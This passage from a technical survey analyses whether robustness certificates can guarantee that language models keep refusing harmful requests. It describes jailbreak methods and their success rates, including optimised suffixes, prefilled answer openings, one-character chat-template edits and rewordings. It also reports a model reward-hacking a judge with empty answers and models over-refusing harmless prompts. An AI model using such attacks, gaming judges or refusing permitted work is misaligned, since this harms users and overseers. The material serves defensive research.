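The model's true sensitivity may be far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴, because the calculation multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, and one input may not be able to trigger them all. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal movements and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged.

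The bound also appears loose because the activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, stay small. The calculation works out how large the activations could become at each layer, then uses those sizes to bound the steepness of attention. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case.

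That evidence comes from ordinary text, but an attacker looks for unusual inputs. Small activations also do not rule out a steep slope. The true constant could lie anywhere below the bound, and finding it would take either a tighter proof or a search for pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack, but on small image classifiers. Of two classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45%, the one with a bound of 15 withstood larger changes to the image than the one with a bound of 7,619.

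Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed an attention layer that moves each vector a step downhill on a convex function determined by the context. If the step is short enough, the layer never pushes two vectors further apart. The transformer's output has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the current token's vector and a finite Lipschitz constant in the context, where replacing one of n tokens counts as a change of only 1/n of the distance between the two embeddings. They proved that such transformers can approximate, to any accuracy, every function with a single numerical output that obeys the same limits.

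The theorem could apply to a refusal score because the score is a single number, but it doesn't extend to a full next-token distribution. The safe step length also depends on which vectors can reach each layer, and Furuya and colleagues say this set is hard to estimate. More importantly, the theorem covers only target functions that are already smooth, and a good refusal score cannot be smooth between "cake" and "bomb" unless their embeddings are far apart.

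### What models do between tokens

Bounds describe the worst case. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) studied typical behaviour by giving six families of open models inputs that no text could produce.

In one set of experiments, researchers gave tokens fractional durations. A token's duration multiplies its weight in the attention average, so four tokens with a duration of one half count as much as two ordinary ones. The researchers asked Llama 3 how many fruits appear in "apple apple apple apple" and gradually reduced the durations of the four words. The model's most likely answer moved smoothly from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if they had treated tokens as indivisible. When the researchers reduced the durations of whole sentences instead,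 the figure was 205%.

In another set of experiments, they replaced a word with a point on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". When they asked whether the fruit was red, Llama 3's answer shifted gradually from yes to no as the point moved towards "bananas". When they asked for the fruit's most common colour, several models answered "green" around the middle of the line, although they answered "red" at the "apples" end and "yellow" at the "bananas" end.

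Since a transformer is continuous, its probabilities must change gradually at some scale. Marro and colleagues show that the change can be spread over much of the distance between two tokens, and that the answers along the way make sense. This is evidence that models are often fairly smooth on harmless questions, but it doesn't provide a Lipschitz constant, and the experiments did not involve refusals. The green fruit example also shows that behaviour at two tokens does not determine behaviour between them. A model could refuse at two tokens and comply at a point between them, or have a wide safe region around one token and still comply at a neighbouring token.

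### The gap between token embeddings

Suppose a model's score for refusing a harmful request exceeds its score for complying by 3, and moving one token's embedding by up to 1 unit changes each score by at most 5 times the distance moved. The certified radius is then 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3. If the nearest other token is at distance 0.9, the certificate covers no other token.

The constant would have to be below 3/(2 × 0.9), or about 1.7, for the certificate to cover that nearest token. Even then, it might cover only a harmless variant, such as the same word with a capital letter. But an attacker can choose any token in the vocabulary. If most tokens are about 1.4 away, the constant would have to be below 1.1 throughout a ball of that radius to cover them. That ball would contain most of the vocabulary, including words that should change the answer.

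The best bounded transformer is far from this. Newhouse and colleagues capped the size of embeddings at 1, measured as the root mean square of the entries, so two full-size embeddings at right angles are about 1.4 apart. Even if their bound of 10 applied to each score separately, certifying a swap between two such embeddings would require a margin of more than 28, which means the model would have to assign its chosen token over a trillion times the probability of the runner-up.

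Inserting a token changes the number of embedding vectors, so the straight-line distance between the old and new prompts is undefined. A certificate based on that distance cannot cover an attack that appends text to a request, unless the original prompt already contains filler tokens for the attacker to replace.

*NLP Verification* (2024) describes related failures, which it calls the "embedding gap", in classifiers that represent a whole sentence as one vector. A small ball around a training sentence's vector may be easy to verify but contain no new sentences of the same class. A larger region may contain a sentence with a different meaning, because the embedding put it in the wrong place. It is also hard to tell which sentences a region contains, because an arbitrary vector can't be turned back into text. Certificates that rely on adding random noise to embeddings, which a later section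 covers, have the same problems.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Training can still use vectors that lie between token embeddings. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Searching over tokens is slow, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, searched over embeddings. For each harmful request, they took ten gradient steps to find small shifts in the token embeddings that made a harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to refuse on the shifted embeddings, and used ordinary conversations to keep it helpful.

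They limited each shift to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Two embeddings of average size at right angles are about 14 times as far apart as the larger limit, so the shifted vectors almost never match a token's embedding. The training still helped against attacks made of real text. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained this way. It succeeded 40% of the time against a version trained on token attacks, even though that training took at least 299 times as much computation. One model trained in the same way but without the shifts did not become more robust, so the shifts themselves seem to matter.

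*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation of the experimental results. It proves an upper bound on the error under attack of a simplified transformer, without the softmax, trained to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. The bound falls as the shifts used in training get larger. However, the inputs in this theorem are vectors of real numbers that the attacker can change by any small amount, whereas an attacker changing text has to switch between discrete tokens. The theorem makes the experimental results less surprising, but it does not show that the protection extends to text.

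Later tests with more attacks showed that the protection was uneven. *MixAT* (2025) compares models before and after training on embeddings. The table gives the success rates of PAIR and GCG, an attack that appends a suffix optimised token by token. The last column counts a request as broken if any attack in the test suite worked on it.

| Model | Adversarial training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
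| Zephyr-7B | None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Embeddings | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Embeddings of reworded requests | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Llama3-8B | Embeddings | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Training on embeddings greatly reduced the success of optimised suffixes on both models, but on Llama3-8B it did nothing to stop PAIR. *MixAT* proposes rewording each harmful request first and then shifting the embeddings of the new wording (third row). This moves the small balls to parts of the space where an attacker's text is more likely to be. None of these methods gives a certificate, because the training covers only the shifts that the search finds.

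Whether a model refuses a request can depend heavily on wording. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the Zephyr model trained on token attacks refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. They noticed a similar dependence on style in their own models and attribute it to training data made up mostly of commands.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rephrases a request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Such prompts are ordinary text, but they lie far from the training examples in embedding space. Hu and colleagues therefore used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer to a prompt, to write many varied requests that might lead to a given harmful reply. They applied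 embedding shifts to each request and report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also removed the limit on the size of the shifts and restricted only the number of search steps, so their training no longer aims for smoothness within any particular radius.

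## How much can one token change the output in theory?

Certificates around a token's embedding rarely cover another token, because the nearest one is usually too far away. The structure of attention suggests a different kind of bound, which depends on how many tokens change rather than how far apart their embeddings are. Each attention layer takes a weighted average over the prompt, and replacing one item in a long average normally changes the result very little.

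### One token in a long average

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved a formal version of this idea for encoders, which are transformers in which every position averages over the whole input. Changing one token moves the output vector at any other position by at most C/n, where n is the input length. The constant C depends on the model's weights and on the size of its token and position vectors, which must stay bounded.

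The proof for a single attention layer is short. Suppose the attention scores (the inputs to the softmax) all lie between −A and A, and no value vector is longer than V.

1. The numerator of each attention weight is at most e^A, and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(−A). No token therefore gets a weight above e^(2A)/n.
2. Let u be the weighted average of the values of all the other tokens. A token with weight w and value v pulls the output from u to u + w(v − u), which is a shift of at most 2V × e^(2A)/n.
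3. Replacing that token leaves u unchanged and swaps one such shift for another, so the output moves by at most 4V × e^(2A)/n.

This argument accounts for both the new value and the new attention weights. Hahn's printed calculation leaves out the change in the weights, but that change is also of order 1/n. In the next layer, the changed position may hold a very different vector, but its weight is of order 1/n. The vectors at all other positions change only by order 1/n, so the average also changes by order 1/n. Each further layer increases the constant without changing the rate.

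The constant matters a great deal. If V and A are both 1, replacing one of 1,000 tokens moves the output by at most 0.03. Raising A to 5 raises the bound to 88, although two averages of vectors of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. The bound is then informative only for inputs of more than about 44,000 tokens. It is this weak partly because a single token can receive most of the attention. A token whose score is 10 higher than all the others gets 96% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and its share falls to 2% only when the prompt reaches a million tokens.

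### PARITY

Hahn's bound limits what an encoder can compute with confidence. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so PARITY's sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that alter its output, is n for every string of length n. If two strings differ in one bit, an encoder that solves the task must give "odd" a probability above 1/2 for one and below 1/2 for the other. Under the bound, these probabilities differ by at most order 1/n, so both must approach 1/2 as strings get longer.

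Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that an encoder can still always tell whether a string has an odd number of ones. Their construction has two layers. The first averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the string's length, and each position then checks whether its index equals k. In the second layer, one attention head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the difference between them shows whether k is odd. For even n, the final score has size 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant chosen by the designer. With c = 1 and n = 100, the encoder gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, the more likely answer was always correct.

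A token can reverse the model's answer while changing that answer's probability by less than 0.0001. A bound on the change in probability rules out a reversal only if the top answer also leads the alternatives by a large enough margin.

Chiang and Cholak also found two ways to restore confidence. Layer normalisation can stretch a tiny score to full size, but only if the small number that implementations add under the square root is zero. If that number is positive, the slope is finite and Hahn's bound applies again. Their other method multiplies the attention scores by log n, so that one token can keep a large share of the attention as the input length n grows. On FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit, a standard transformer trained on strings of 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000 bits, and the scaling fixed this.

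Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one layer is not enough to compute PARITY, settling an open question. Averaged over all strings of length n, the sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows only about as fast as √n, while PARITY's is n. The result holds even with no margin requirement. They also built a four-layer transformer for PARITY that works with masked attention and without layer normalisation, but its position vectors grow with the length of the input, so bounds of Hahn's kind don't apply to it.

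### Why training tends to avoid sensitive functions

Chiang and Cholak tried many settings and could not train a transformer to compute PARITY, although a solution exists. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through the loss landscape, which is how the model's error varies with its weights. They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n, even a tiny random change to its weights substantially changes its outputs on long inputs. The solution is therefore a very narrow minimum of the error, which gradient-based training is unlikely to find.

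They trained small encoders on four tasks, using strings of 4 to 30 bits. For PARITY, the pit narrowed steadily as the strings got longer. For FIRST, MAJORITY (are most bits ones?) and MEAN (what fraction are ones?), the pit was orders of magnitude wider and changed little with length. They also trained encoders on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. On the remaining strings, the encoders' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one.

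This is a reason to expect trained models to be less sensitive than their architecture allows. However, the theorem concerns encoders in the limit of very long inputs, and it covers only average sensitivity over random strings. Low average sensitivity doesn't rule out individual prompts that are much more sensitive, and an attacker would look for those. For example, in MAJORITY with 101 bits, about 8 of the 101 possible flips change the result on average. If 80 of the bits are ones, no single flip changes it, but if 51 are ones, flipping any one of those 51 does.

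### The continuity theorem for models that generate text

Chat models use masked attention, so the second position averages over only two tokens. Replacing the first token can greatly change the vectors at the first few positions, and later positions use these vectors in the next layer. As it stands, Hahn's proof does not apply to masked attention.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem that does cover it. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any two prompts of the same length with the same last token,

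if their relative Hamming distance is at most δ, then no next-token probability differs by more than ε.

δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the prompt. The theorem requires compact positional encoding, meaning the numbers that represent positions stay within a fixed range however long the prompt is. The widely used rotary encoding qualifies, but scaling attention by log n does not. The last token has to stay the same because its vector passes directly through the residual connections to the output and it supplies the query that sets the final attention weights.

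The proof works because the early positions that a change can badly disturb make up only a small share of a long prompt. Pasten and colleagues show that after every layer, most positions, including the last, still hold nearly the same vectors.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, worked out the rate for a standard masked transformer with L layers. Replacing one token other than the last changes the output by at most

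C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the model. Replacing K tokens changes it by at most K times as much. The logarithms come from the early positions. After one layer, position j has moved by about 1/j, and the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n is about (ln n)/n. Each further layer can add another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also constructed transformers that reach this rate, so no better one holds in general.

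For deep models, the formula can't show that the effect of one token shrinks as the input grows, at least at realistic lengths. With 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n rises until n reaches e³¹, or about 29 trillion tokens, though the true effect need not rise with it.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gives a related bound with explicit constants and checks it against real models. The bound applies to two different prompts followed by the same text, and it is informative only when that text is much longer than P × e^Δ, where P is the length of the prompt and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at a position. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the early layers afterwards. Since e¹⁷ is about 24 million, even a one-token prompt would need far more than 24 million tokens after it for the bound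 to be informative, but the model can read only 2,048.

The influence of a prompt did fade in practice, but more slowly than 1/n. In most layers of trained models, the difference between the hidden states fell roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. That is a ten- to eighteenfold drop between the 16th and the 1,024th token. These figures describe typical prompts and ordinary text, so they do not bound the effect of a carefully chosen token.

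### Tests with zeros and with code

Pasten and colleagues tested their theorem on a prompt that asked models to continue a string of 190 zeros. For each setting, they made 100 copies and altered a fixed number of randomly chosen zeros in each, but never the last zero. They counted how many copies led the model to predict something other than zero. With one altered zero, every model still predicted zero for all 100 copies. With nine, all but two of the models did.

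Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, changes in the middle had less, and changes near the beginning had almost none. Replacing ordinary attention with the log n version made the models much more sensitive, as the theory predicts.

These results fit the theorem, but they don't measure how much harm one token can do. A hundred random choices among 189 positions cover only about 78 of them. The new symbol was always a 1, and zero usually remained a reasonable continuation. An attacker can choose both the position and the replacement, and would probably choose a late position.

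In a second experiment, Pasten and colleagues tested edits that should change a model's answer. They wrote 100 Python functions in two versions that differed in one token, such as "for" in place of "=", so that only one version was valid code, and asked models whether the code would compile. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions in 21% of cases, and Phi-4 never did. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did much better but still made errors in at least 20% of cases.

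The 21% matter more for a safety guarantee than the other 79%, which a programmer would count as failures. In the 21%, one token in a prompt of well over 100 was enough to change a model's answer, so a one-token change is already too large for the theorem to rule out a different answer.

### What a safety case could take from the theorem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. If a developer wants to use the continuity theorem in a safety case, the condition on the last token is not an obstacle. Chat software wraps each message in a template, which often ends in fixed tokens such as a marker that opens the model's turn. The user can't change these tokens, so any two prompts end the same way.

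The size of δ is a much bigger problem, because the theorem proves only that some δ exists, and nobody knows its value for a deployed model. One could calculate a value from the proof, but it shrinks extremely fast with depth. Even if no layer amplified changes, a tolerance of 0.1 at the top would require 0.005 one layer down, then about 0.00001, then less than 10⁻¹⁰. With four layers, the result would cover a one-token change only in prompts of more than 10 billion tokens.

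One substitution in a prompt of n tokens has relative Hamming distance 1/n, so the theorem covers it only if n is at least 1/δ. If δ were 0.001, the prompt would need at least 1,000 tokens for the theorem to cover one substitution and 10,000 to cover ten, so an attacker could avoid the guarantee by writing a shorter prompt.

Like certificates around embeddings, the theorem applies only to prompts of equal length, so it covers substitutions but not insertions. Padding the original prompt to the same length doesn't solve this, because inserting a token near the start shifts every later token by one place, so the two prompts may differ at almost every position. The theorem can be used to compare two suffixes of equal length after the same request, but not a request with a suffix and one without.

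Where the theorem does apply, it may guarantee the same first token for prompts that need different answers. In a long enough prompt, replacing "cake" with "bomb" is also a small change. A model that answers the harmless version with a clear margin must then begin its answer to the harmful version with the same token. Pasten and colleagues describe this as a choice between doubts, where the model gives up its margin, and dilemmas, where it treats some pairs of prompts alike although they need different answers. Qiao and colleagues similarly conclude that on very long inputs a transformer cannot be both confident and correct on tasks where a few tokens decide the answer.

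### From a small change in probability to a different answer

All these bounds concern probabilities, but a user receives tokens. Evans and colleagues report that small edits and paraphrases usually change next-token probabilities only modestly. Even a modest change can alter the reply if two openings are almost equally likely. Suppose a model begins its reply with either a refusal or an agreement, and changing one token in the prompt lowers the probability of refusal from 0.52 to 0.48. If the software always picks the most likely token, that edit switches the reply from refusal to agreement every time.

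Software can also draw the token at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them.

| Temperature | Refusals before the change | Refusals after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
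| Most likely token | 100% | 0% |

A margin prevents the jump if it is more than twice the largest change in any probability. In the example the margin is only 0.04, so every change would have to stay below 0.02. A margin can also shrink unnoticed. If the software picks the most likely token, an edit that lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.6 leaves the reply unchanged, but a much smaller drop is then enough to change it.

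Once the first tokens of two replies differ, the difference can affect later tokens, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. The two inputs now end in different tokens, so the continuity theorem no longer applies, and the new token comes late in the text, where changes have the most effect. A reply that opens with agreement also tends to continue that way, as Carlini and colleagues found with harmful output.

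At temperature 1, one can still bound the difference between whole replies by adding up the differences at each step, as Xiang does. If the edit changes each next-token distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation distance for as long as the replies agree, the chance of any given kind of 500-token reply changes by at most 0.5, which is a weak guarantee even though each step is very stable. This method doesn't work when the software picks the most likely token, because a single step can then move the chance of refusal from 1 to 0.

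Changing one token can reverse the answer of a model that writes out its reasoning, even when no step is a near tie. Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY becomes easy when a transformer writes down a running result after each bit, because each step then depends on only a few tokens. Flipping the first bit flips every later running result and the final answer, and the model can still be fully confident at every step. Pasten and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the model writes a fixed number of intermediate tokens, but not if that number grows with prompt length.

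## What do one-token jailbreaks show?

The bounds on attention allow a single token to reverse a model's answer, and experiments have found cases where one does. A chat model's input contains the user's text, the template around it and, once the model starts writing, the answer so far. The implications for a certificate depend heavily on which of these contains the token.

| What the attacker changes | Size of the change in tokens | Does a certificate for small edits to the user's text cover it? |
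|---|---|---|
| One token of the user's text | 1 | Yes |
| One token of the chat template | 1 | No, because it treats the template as fixed |
| The opening of the model's answer | Often 5 to 40 | No |
| A long optimised suffix after the request | Usually 20 or more | Only if it allows that many insertions |

### What a single failure proves

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98, and replacing one token of the request lowers this to 0.10. The two prompts are at Hamming distance 1, so the Lipschitz constant of the refusal score is at least 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. The decision also changes from refusal to compliance, so no method can produce a valid certificate of radius 1 at the original prompt.

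This failure makes any certificate that uses one constant for all prompts useless at every prompt. The margin between refusing and complying is never more than 1, so with K = 0.88 the certified radius is at most 1/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.57, which is less than one edit. Even a drop of 0.5 at a single prompt would rule out every such certificate.

A certificate computed at another prompt can still be valid if it uses a bound that holds only near that prompt. The failure only limits the certificate's radius. If that prompt is 12 substitutions away from the wording the model answered, the certificate can cover at most 11 substitutions.

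Edits that change more tokens give weaker bounds on the effect of a single-token change. Suppose a rewording replaces 12 tokens and lowers the refusal score from 0.98 to 0.10. If the replacements are made one at a time, at least one must lower the score by at least 0.88/12, or about 0.07. For a 20-token suffix with the same effect, at least one insertion must lower it by at least 0.044. An average over prompts also gives a bound. If the same one-token edit lowers the refusal rate across a set of prompts by 40 percentage points, then, apart from sampling error, it must lower the refusal score by at least 0.40 on at least one prompt.

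### One character in the chat template

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added one ordinary character to the end of the chat template, just before the model's answer. They tested eight families of open models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. They checked 80 replies by hand and found that this method had classified 74 correctly. The table shows the share of harmful replies from the smaller models.

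| Model | Normal template | One character added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

If distance means edit distance over the whole input, including the template, Vicuna's constant is at least 0.97. But we can't infer much from this about edits to the user's text, because Vicuna's rate stayed at 3% when Lin and colleagues put the same character directly before or after that text. The continuity theorem requires both inputs to end in the same token, so it doesn't cover the template edit.

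Users of a hosted chatbot normally can't edit the template. Lin and colleagues present the edit as a probe of the model, though they note that an engineer could easily add the character by accident. A developer can guard against that mistake by checking that the deployed template matches the one used in training.

The effect seems to come from the models' training data. Tokenizers usually merge this character with its neighbours, so it rarely appears as a separate token. In a sample of web text, numbers followed the separate token more often than anything else did. With the character added, many of the affected models began a numbered list instead of a refusal.

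Llama-2 is also less robust than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues found other single characters by brute force on Vicuna, and these led Llama-2 to reply without a refusal phrase to up to 37% of the requests. Some of those replies may have been gibberish, which was more common with other characters.

### Rewording the user's text

Studies of changes to the user's text have mostly reworded whole phrases. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 harmful requests that each of two older OpenAI models refused and reworded each request in 25 ways. GPT-4o still refused 95.6% of the reworded requests, and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But at least one rewording got full or partial compliance for 28% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1.

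These failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every rewording had the same 4.4% chance of getting past GPT-4o, about 67% of requests would have had at least one success. The success rate also depended on what was requested. On GPT-4.1, it was 24% for ransomware notes and zero for malware code. This pattern is compatible with a refusal score that is stable around many prompts, as a local certificate requires, and unstable around others. However, some rewordings changed the request itself by asking for less detail or adding safety limits. Heverin also collected only one response per rewording, so some successes may reflect random sampling.

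In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed only the grammar of 100 harmful commands, rewriting them in seven other forms, such as questions and conditional sentences. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. The conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over the plain command.

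Counting a jailbreak as successful if the model complies in any of ten attempts makes its effect look larger than the drop in the refusal score. A model that complies 10% of the time will comply at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The refusal score could therefore fall only from 1 to 0.9 while the reported success rate rises from 0 to 65%. For Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose by 60 points with ten attempts but by 24 points when the model always picked the most likely token.

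Newer models differ widely in how much a prompt's framing affects them. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured refusals on biological research prompts, with 180 responses per model and framing. Across four alternative framings, the refusal rate varied by 5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 26.7 for DeepSeek R1 and 86.7 for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 was stable, but it refused at least 83% of the harmless prompts under every framing, so a certificate for this behaviour would mostly guarantee mistaken refusals.

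None of these three studies isolates the effect of one token. A direct test would run a model on every one-token substitution of a harmful request. A certificate that covers a one-token change doesn't necessarily cover a one-character typing error, because the error can make the tokenizer split the word differently and change several tokens at once.

### The first few tokens of the answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes how a model starts its answer. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training, using 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set. At each position in a harmful answer, they used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token predictions of each model's two versions differed. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens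 than later on.

They also made the versions without safety training begin their answers with a short refusal phrase. Without one, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. With the most effective phrase, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe even if safety training teaches it only to open with a refusal.

This is fragile because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the model gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand times. If someone supplies the opening, only the second factor remains, and the probability rises to 0.9. People can do this with any model they run themselves, or through a service that lets them write the start of the answer.

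Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started to help. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no training on how to recover from a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, often paired with responses that begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

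| Attack on HEx-PHI | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of the answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training worked best against supplied openings, which it covered directly. It only halved the success of optimised suffixes, although these are also designed to produce a compliant opening.

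Other repairs change where the model makes the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless content are much easier to tell apart from hidden states at the template tokens that introduce the model's turn than from those at the last token of the answer. It therefore inserts these tokens again partway through an answer so the model can reassess what it has written. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and an explicit decision before it responds. This spreads the effect of training over the assessment, but the response still depends heavily on one decision token.

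### Fixing the opening token as a defence

Controlling the first token can also protect a model. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected 72 refusals from each model and recorded the first token of each. Their defence makes every answer, harmful or not, begin with one of these tokens. This is usually "I", which can begin a helpful answer as easily as a refusal. The model then continues normally.

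Tests of the defence covered four open models and eight jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts per method. The average attack success rate across the methods fell from 78.5% to 8% on Vicuna-7B, from 50.8% to 15% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 11% to 1% on Llama-2-7B. The defence was less effective against an attack that hides the request inside a story, which still worked 46% of the time on Vicuna.

Part of the benefit comes from disrupting the opening the attacker wanted. Against the rewriting attack PAIR, starting the response with a neutral greeting cut Vicuna's failure rate from 88% to 46%, and the refusal token cut it to 6%. On Llama-2, the greeting made no difference, while the refusal token cut the rate from 18% to zero.

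Gu and colleagues also tried suffixes optimised against the defence, and none of 20 prompts succeeded on any model. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and because they optimised the suffixes only on Llama-2 before trying them on the other models. The defence also raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 12% to 20.8%.

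Newer models seem to open their refusals in the same way. All the refusals that Gu and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". This doesn't prove that their safety training is shallow, because a model could begin every refusal with the same word and still recover from a harmful opening.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Language models that act as judges can also fail on a single token. When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model in training had learned to write short opening phrases with no solution after them, and that the judge marked these correct (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*).

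They then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, including single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. The judges also saw the question and the correct answer. The questions came from five test sets covering mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows how often judges accepted these answers, on average and for the worst combination of answer and test set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
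|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

In this experiment the token is the whole answer, so a real solution of 200 tokens is about 200 edits away. The high acceptance rates therefore don't show that changing one token of a real solution would mislead the judge. But several of the empty answers were single punctuation marks, and the judge treated them differently. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one mark 9.6% of the time and another 53.6% of the time. If each mark is one token, swapping them is a single edit that changes the acceptance rate by 0.44, so the Lipschitz constant of the acceptance score is at least 0.44.

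These errors matter for doubly-efficient debate even without a bound on single edits, because its Lipschitz condition depends on a judge's worst disagreement with people. Qwen2.5-72B agreed well with people on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). But its distance from a competent human judge is close to 1 on some empty answers, so the condition gives no useful guarantee.

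For the last row of the table, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 first sentences of solutions, which they labelled as wrong. Training on the ordinary examples alone reduced the average error to 1.1%, but the worst case was still 11.5%. The retrained judge agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

Asking the same judge several times is less reliable. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, its average error on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Combining different models can work better. Maloyan (2026) reports in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that a committee of seven different models cut the success rate of attacks on a Gemma-3-4B judge from 73.8% to 19.3%.

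### Is training or discreteness to blame?

Maloyan attributes jailbreaks, hidden triggers and misled judges all to models' sensitivity to small changes in discrete token space. The thesis also proves that, for attacks limited to small changes, vulnerability is at most one minus the expected probability that a decision survives such changes. This bound holds whatever makes the decisions unstable, so it doesn't show that discreteness is the cause.

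The experiments suggest that training is a more likely cause than discrete input. Adding the template character broke Vicuna on every request but never broke Llama-2, which uses the same tokenizer. Lin and colleagues also trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, but for one copy they put the troublesome character at the start of each example. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time on that copy and 99% on the other. Such failures don't require discrete input, since Carlini and colleagues easily broke models through images, which can change by very small amounts.

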